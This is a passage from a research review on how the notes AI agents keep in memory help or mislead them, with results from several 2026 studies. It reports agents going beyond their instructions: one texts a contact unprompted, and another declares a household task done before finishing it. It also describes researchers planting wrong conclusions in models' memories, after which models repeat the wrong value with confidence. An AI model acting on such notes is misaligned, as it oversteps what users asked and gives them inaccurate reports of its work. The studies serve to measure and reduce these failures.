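The padding test doesn't show that extra length is harmless, because it has no condition without padding. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory in the paper's main experiment but 28.2% with 99,000 tokens of padding. If the two tests used comparable puzzles, which isn't clear, the first 99,000 tokens lowered the score by about ten points and the next 690,000 lowered it by fewer than four. That would match what other researchers found with unrelated chat, where performance fell early and then levelled off.

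The main experiment also compared several kinds of memory on new puzzles.

| GPT-5.4's memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6 |
| Lessons, rewritten after every puzzle | 43.2 |
| Lessons, added or deleted but never edited | 64.0 |
| Full records with correct solutions | 76.6 |

The model could use past solutions well, but rewriting them as lessons lost most of the benefit. Some lessons merged different kinds of puzzle, and others left out the conditions under which they applied. In the shopping task, one lesson led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product, and deleting that lesson raised the success rate.

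Bad lessons like this are misleading passages that the model itself wrote. As with other false passages, the harm they do depends partly on the instructions. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to treat its notes as tentative hints, its accuracy with a badly degraded memory rose from 47.9% to 66.3%.

### Why agents fail tasks they could already do

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 cases in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved a task in all three attempts without memory but failed it with one of five memory systems. The agent did household tasks, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and tasks in everyday apps. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failure with a successful run, found where they first diverged, and assigned a cause.

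| Cause | Failures | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong note | 70 | 19.7 |
| It applied a sound note to a task the note didn't cover | 41 | 11.5 |
| It misused a sound note that did apply | 45 | 12.7 |
| It followed a sound note and missed a better one | 28 | 7.9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48.2 |

A wrong note is a misleading passage. In one household task, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp, which required holding the vase. According to its notes, such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, so the agent switched on the lamp and declared the task done. A true note applied to a task it doesn't cover is closer to a topical distractor, since it concerns something similar but irrelevant.

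Some of the failures unrelated to memory must be due to chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in at least two of three earlier attempts. With a memory of plain lessons, it failed only 6.5%, so that memory seems to have prevented more failures than it caused, although some notes still misled the agent.

The judge could also have missed some distraction, because it looked for signs of a note's influence in what the agent wrote and did. The tests with pseudo-words showed that text can change an answer without leaving such signs, and those failures would be counted in the last row. The 11.5% is therefore not an estimate of all failures caused by irrelevant notes.

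In a second version of the memory, each lesson linked to the record of the task it came from, and the prompt told the agent to consult that record when a lesson seemed doubtful. The agent failed 4.5% of previously solved tasks, down from 6.5%. Failures due to wrong or misapplied notes fell from 26 to 13. Both versions contained the same lessons, so the improvement probably came from giving the agent a way to check them.

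### Random text and altered details

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) directly compared random text with plausible errors. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of chat, each about 130,000 tokens. Every night it updated its notes from the day's transcript, and later answered questions from the notes alone. Before each update, Zou corrupted up to 40% of the messages. One version replaced messages with passages from *Moby-Dick* or inserted words from the book. The other changed details to plausible wrong ones or swapped in a message from an earlier day.

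With clean transcripts, Claude answered 76% of the questions correctly after the last night. When 40% of the messages were corrupt, it scored 76% if the corruption was random text and 60% if it was altered details. The difference was larger for questions whose answer appeared in several messages, some corrupt and at least one intact. Claude answered 79% of 57 such questions correctly with random text and 40% of 67 with altered details, compared with 75% when the transcripts were clean.

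These two groups are small, come from only three chat histories, and don't contain exactly the same questions. Still, a 39-point gap is too large to be explained by the number of questions alone. Random text lowered accuracy when it left no intact copy of the answer, from 12 of 23 questions with clean transcripts to 8 of the same 23.

Claude apparently recognised the random text and left it out. In the one run that Zou checked, the notes contained nothing from *Moby-Dick* but included 112 remarks that parts of the transcript were corrupt, although the prompt never mentioned corruption. The notes from the corresponding run with altered details contained one such remark.

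Zou credits pretraining for this, which is plausible, but the study didn't compare models with different pretraining. If Zou is right, pretraining protected Claude in a different way from the one described at the start. It couldn't have supplied the answers, because the questions were about users' personal details. It could only have helped Claude notice that a whaling story didn't belong in the chat. Claude was also deciding what to write down, which involves leaving things out, so it might not ignore the same text while answering a question. Topical distractors from a search would also be harder to recognise as irrelevant than text from *Moby-Dick*.

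### Acting on a bad note

An agent may act on a mistake before anyone can check it. In one failure described by Lee, Choi and colleagues, the user asked the agent to do what a contact named Ronald had requested in his last message. Ronald wanted an Amazon order and a Venmo payment request. The agent also followed a note about replying to people who ask for information, and texted Ronald an unrequested confirmation. The note was sound for other tasks, so checking it for errors wouldn't have prevented the message.

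*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) found that the agent's options also affected whether a bad note led to a bad action. Kwon planted a wrong conclusion, such as a total of $55, in each model's memory and removed the prices it was based on. The model then learned where the error was but not the correct value. Four of eight models confidently repeated the wrong value, although they declined to answer when the memory was empty. Adding neutral filler to the note didn't help, but keeping the original prices did.

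The other models usually declined to answer in both cases. But when they had to fill in a required field and couldn't abstain, they entered the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time with the bad note and never with an empty memory. Because Kwon planted the errors, these rates measure how models respond to a bad note, not how often real memories contain one.

Kwon also tested models on customer-service tasks in which they had to choose an action. When escalating the case was an option, frontier models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time, while open models and GPT-4o-mini did so 78% to 96% of the time. Without that option, three of the four frontier models also took the wrong action, and only Claude Opus 4.8 refused.
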